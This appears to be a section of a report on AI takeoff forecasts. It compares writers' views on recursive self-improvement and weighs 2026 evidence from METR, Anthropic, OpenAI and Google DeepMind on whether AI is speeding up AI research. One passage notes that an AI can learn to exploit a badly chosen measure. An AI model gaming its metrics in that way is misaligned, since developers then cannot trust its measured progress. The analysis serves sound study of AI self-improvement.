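Takeoff forecasts differ on whether AI can do the parts of research that have no clear score. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who trains language models, thinks it will struggle. He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development, but argues that runaway improvement needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and loses no efficiency as it runs, and that friction breaks all three conditions. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's prediction error, but the best researchers have the harder job of making many ideas work together in one model. Adding more agents therefore brings more repetition. Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

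METR later found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, which is some evidence against that forecast. But it doesn't refute the argument, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to do well.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that measurable progress is enough for AI development. Mathematicians want to understand, so solving many problems gives them only part of what they value. AI companies want whatever works, and progress in AI over the past 15 years has needed little new theory. Persistence and wide knowledge should therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. He cites an AI researcher's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

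A critic objects that choosing the right measure is most of the work, since AI will learn to exploit a bad one. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He adds that better learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers built the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

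A model could improve on every test its developers chose and still get worse at planning research. Patel expects AI to make as much progress in one year as it made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or roughly six years' worth. That is more than in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's model, but well within their range.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may come to automate AI research. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations outside the laboratory change, and they don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence. This argument is convincing for medicine or government, but it applies less to the software loop, because an AI company can put a better model to work on its own research within days.

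*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the evidence allows an explosion but doesn't establish one. It has the broadest group of authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. If r stayed at published central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

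Many obstacles could prevent progress this fast. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether compute would limit progress, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would. Training runs can now take three months or more, so at the tenfold pace, more than two years' worth of progress would have to happen during one run. That is possible only if training becomes much faster or developers can keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

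### Where the positions differ

| Position | Strength of feedback | Cycle time | Ceiling | What could hold the loop back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Far above the threshold | Very short | Far above human level | Little, once AI can get its own resources |
| Hanson | Strong across the economy, weak in one team | Set by the wider economy | Not central | Dependence on other people's innovations |
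| Christiano | Strong, but builds up gradually | Shortens gradually | Not central | Earlier AI has already taken the easy gains |
| Davidson and Houlden | r of 0.4–3.6 | Falls as software improves | 6–16 years of progress away | Fixed compute, which labour can partly replace |
| AI Futures Project | Depends on research taste | Includes retraining | Limits of intelligence | Compute for experiments |
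| Lambert | Weakens as systems grow more complex | Not central | Not specified | Work that has no single score |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Real, but may not lead to superintelligence | Set by organizations | Not specified | Institutions and open-ended tasks |
| Patel | Strong | Short enough for six years of progress in one | Above the best human experts | Little, if good measures exist |
| Chan and colleagues | Probably above the threshold after full automation | Uncertain | Not estimated | Compute, data, slow processes and tasks AI can't do |

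Few of these writers disagree about the ceiling, and most give no figure for it. They differ mainly on feedback and on what could hold the loop back, which are hard to separate in practice. For example, the work Lambert describes as unmeasurable would appear as a low value of r in a model like Davidson and Houlden's.

### How well have forecasters done?

Past accuracy might help to choose between these positions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

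Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the top score had reached 94% by September. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, as Christiano's critics and Kapoor and colleagues would both expect.

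*AI 2027* did well by this standard. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised that to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027.

These scores are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress over the next year or two, but they are much weaker evidence about takeoff. Todd attributes his early errors mainly to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and a forecaster can extend a trend without any view about r, the ceiling or compute. No forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research has been tested yet.

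## What do measurements from AI companies show so far?

AI now does enough AI research for developers to measure the effect, though it has not yet taken over the work. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. The results differ a lot, partly because the companies counted different things. Few of the figures are direct evidence of whether a self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

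### A faster pace or a rising one?

A company that doubles the pace of its research once will then progress at a faster but steady pace. In self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising as capability rises, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. The index is logarithmic, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in whatever it measures. The table compares a one-time doubling of the pace, to 20 points a year, with a loop in which each year's gain is 20 points plus half of all the points gained since the start.

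| Year | Old pace | Pace doubles once | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 67.5 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 162.5 |

After one year, both faster companies have gained 20 points. Measuring progress within the year does little to distinguish them, because if gains in the accelerating loop rise smoothly, the second half of the year brings only about 22% more progress than the first. No published measurement is precise enough to detect that difference.

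The accelerating column could also describe a company that hires people and buys chips ever faster. To find self-sustaining acceleration, researchers have to subtract the effect of those inputs and check whether the pace of progress still rises with capability. Even if it does, that would not prove that a singularity is coming, because a singularity depends on capability levels that no system has reached.

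### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far, because outsiders did it with the company's private data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The scores covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

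The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

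The 95% interval understates how uncertain the result is because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. They matter because the number of index points that a rise from, say, 80% to 90% on a test is worth depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the rest. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of tasks that its newest models fail, so the scores that matter most for the estimate are the hardest to convert.

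The ratio could also overstate the speedup if Anthropic happened to progress unusually slowly before October 2025. Had the earlier pace been 20% higher, the ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

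Results from Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that a lasting change in pace is more likely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in pace before or after. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. It also raised the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 to 1.9.

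Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This is good evidence that the pace has increased, but it is little help in judging whether the pace is still rising, because METR's main figure compares two averages, and both faster companies in the first table would score 2 on that comparison after a year.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

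METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

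Anthropic's staff also answered informal polls on the company's Slack by reacting with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's survey of AI use for its sample size and questions, and warned that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

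Tadepalli raises a stronger objection to the 80% figure, arguing that extra compute for experiments brings AI's share below half. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut this.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. We would need these data to estimate how strong the loop is. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But publishing everything might not end the argument, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

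Because of the redactions, readers also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it may well be right. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What would a doubling imply about the loop?

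If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026) does the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress had to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. This range assumes that software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, making software progress three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty.

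She notes that this is close to the twelvefold average in the staff polls, but both numbers are so rough that their agreement is weak support. The result also depends heavily on compute for experiments. If that compute had also risen to three times its old trend, three times as much labour would have been enough.

Cotra also points out that a faster pace of software progress fades unless research effort grows faster too, which matters more for the loop. Suppose research effort triples every year, the returns to research, r, are 1, and λ and β in Jones's law are both 0.5. If a one-time boost to research effort doubles the pace of software progress, the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after one year and 1.2 times after two. To keep the pace doubled, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year. If staff and chips stayed on their old trend, AI's contribution would therefore have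 to triple every year.

If progress stayed at twice its old pace, that would therefore be evidence that AI was contributing more and more to research. It would still not be self-sustaining acceleration, because part of the growth in research effort would come from new staff and chips.

Davidson also argues that the speedup makes the loop look stronger whether or not AI caused it. Some of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier to achieve for a given amount of research. People who doubt that AI caused the speedup should therefore think that research pays off better than they had expected. But this argument omits two other possible explanations, extra compute for experiments and an unusually slow earlier period, neither of which would strengthen the loop.

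Mowshowitz says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Cotra gives a similar date for superintelligence, but it holds only if the acceleration compounds, and one year at a faster pace is not enough to show that it does.

### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic's figures are more striking than METR's but less informative about the self-improvement loop. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), citing the company's October securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

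Code volume is a poor measure of research progress because people write more code when it takes less effort. Suppose coding used to take half of the time needed for each research result, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could then at most double the number of results. If engineers produced 45 times as much code, each result would involve at least 22 times as much code as before. Some of the extra code may be useful, for example in additional tests and experiments.

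In September, Anthropic also published a more relevant estimate, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If this only freed people from 26% of their work, they could do 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it is unclear how well they can judge who led it.

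In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if he is right, progress might not keep accelerating.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a formal test for acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*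 (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast. The threshold measures the size of the speedup, so a company could meet it and then continue at a steady pace.

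### OpenAI's uneven agents

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) that its AI agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. These tasks would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

This success rate is better evidence than code volume because it counts finished work. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also keep back tasks they expect agents to fail, so the success rate does not measure the share of all research that AI can do.

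The gap between tasks matters because the task agents do worst can limit how much the whole process speeds up. Suppose a job were half monitoring and half serving code, agents worked instantly, and people did everything that agents failed to do. If agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code, people would be left with 48% of the work and could finish jobs about 2.1 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would increase that only to 2.7 times, while a 79% success rate on serving code would increase it to 4.8 times. In practice the gains would be smaller, because someone has to find out which attempts failed.

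OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, enough to suggest that the company finds AI valuable for research. But OpenAI's actual cost may be much lower than the list price, and the median doesn't show how much the heaviest users spend. To work out the return on a better model, we would also need to know what OpenAI spends on staff and experiments.

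### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported the opposite of METR's finding. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

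Together, the Google and Anthropic results are good evidence that the share of code written by AI doesn't determine the pace of progress. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic's index clearly sped up. The two indexes may not be comparable, though, and no outside group has published an assessment of Google's data like METR's.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors. His claim is compatible with a steady trend, because AI could be contributing more while new ideas become harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The lab might also have sped up since October, but an interview remark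 is much weaker evidence than an index.

### Data that could tell the outcomes apart

AI companies already have much of the information needed to test the self-improvement loop. The table lists some useful measurements and the results we would expect if the loop were strengthening or heading for a stall.

| Measurement | If the loop is strengthening | If the loop is heading for a stall |
|---|---|---|
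| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | Keeps rising because better models are worth more | Levels off although models improve |
| Time from finishing a model to using its successor in research | Keeps falling | Reaches a minimum set by training or testing |
| Progress by teams with fixed staff and chips | Each new model raises the pace by at least as much as the last | Each new model adds less |
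| Experiments needed for each useful improvement | Stays level, or rises more slowly than AI adds experiments | Rises faster than AI adds experiments |
| Capability gains in successive six-month periods, adjusted for staff and compute | Keep growing | Return towards the old pace |

No single row is enough to show whether the loop converges, stalls or diverges. For example, a company might spend more on AI because it expects future models to be useful, and shorter cycles do not speed up progress if each one brings a much smaller gain.

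The most direct test would be to measure research progress at fixed compute. A company could give similar teams the same chips and the same research problem, but assign each team a different generation of AI model. If teams using three successive models worked at relative speeds of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, each new model would have raised the pace by half. If the speeds were 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the latest model would have added little. The trial would be expensive because it would have to use research whose results carry over to large models.

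METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR randomly assigned participants one of the two models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of a model's effect than staff surveys are, but the trial covers only one task, whose result a computer can easily measure. To compare the result with the estimates of loop strength, we would also need to know how many points apart the two models are on a capability index. If they were 4 points apart, the speedup would be about 16% per point, just above the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated was needed to sustain the pace. If they were 10 points apart,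 it would be 6% per point, below their rough estimate of 9% for the actual return. Repeating the trial with later models would show whether the gain per point was growing or shrinking.
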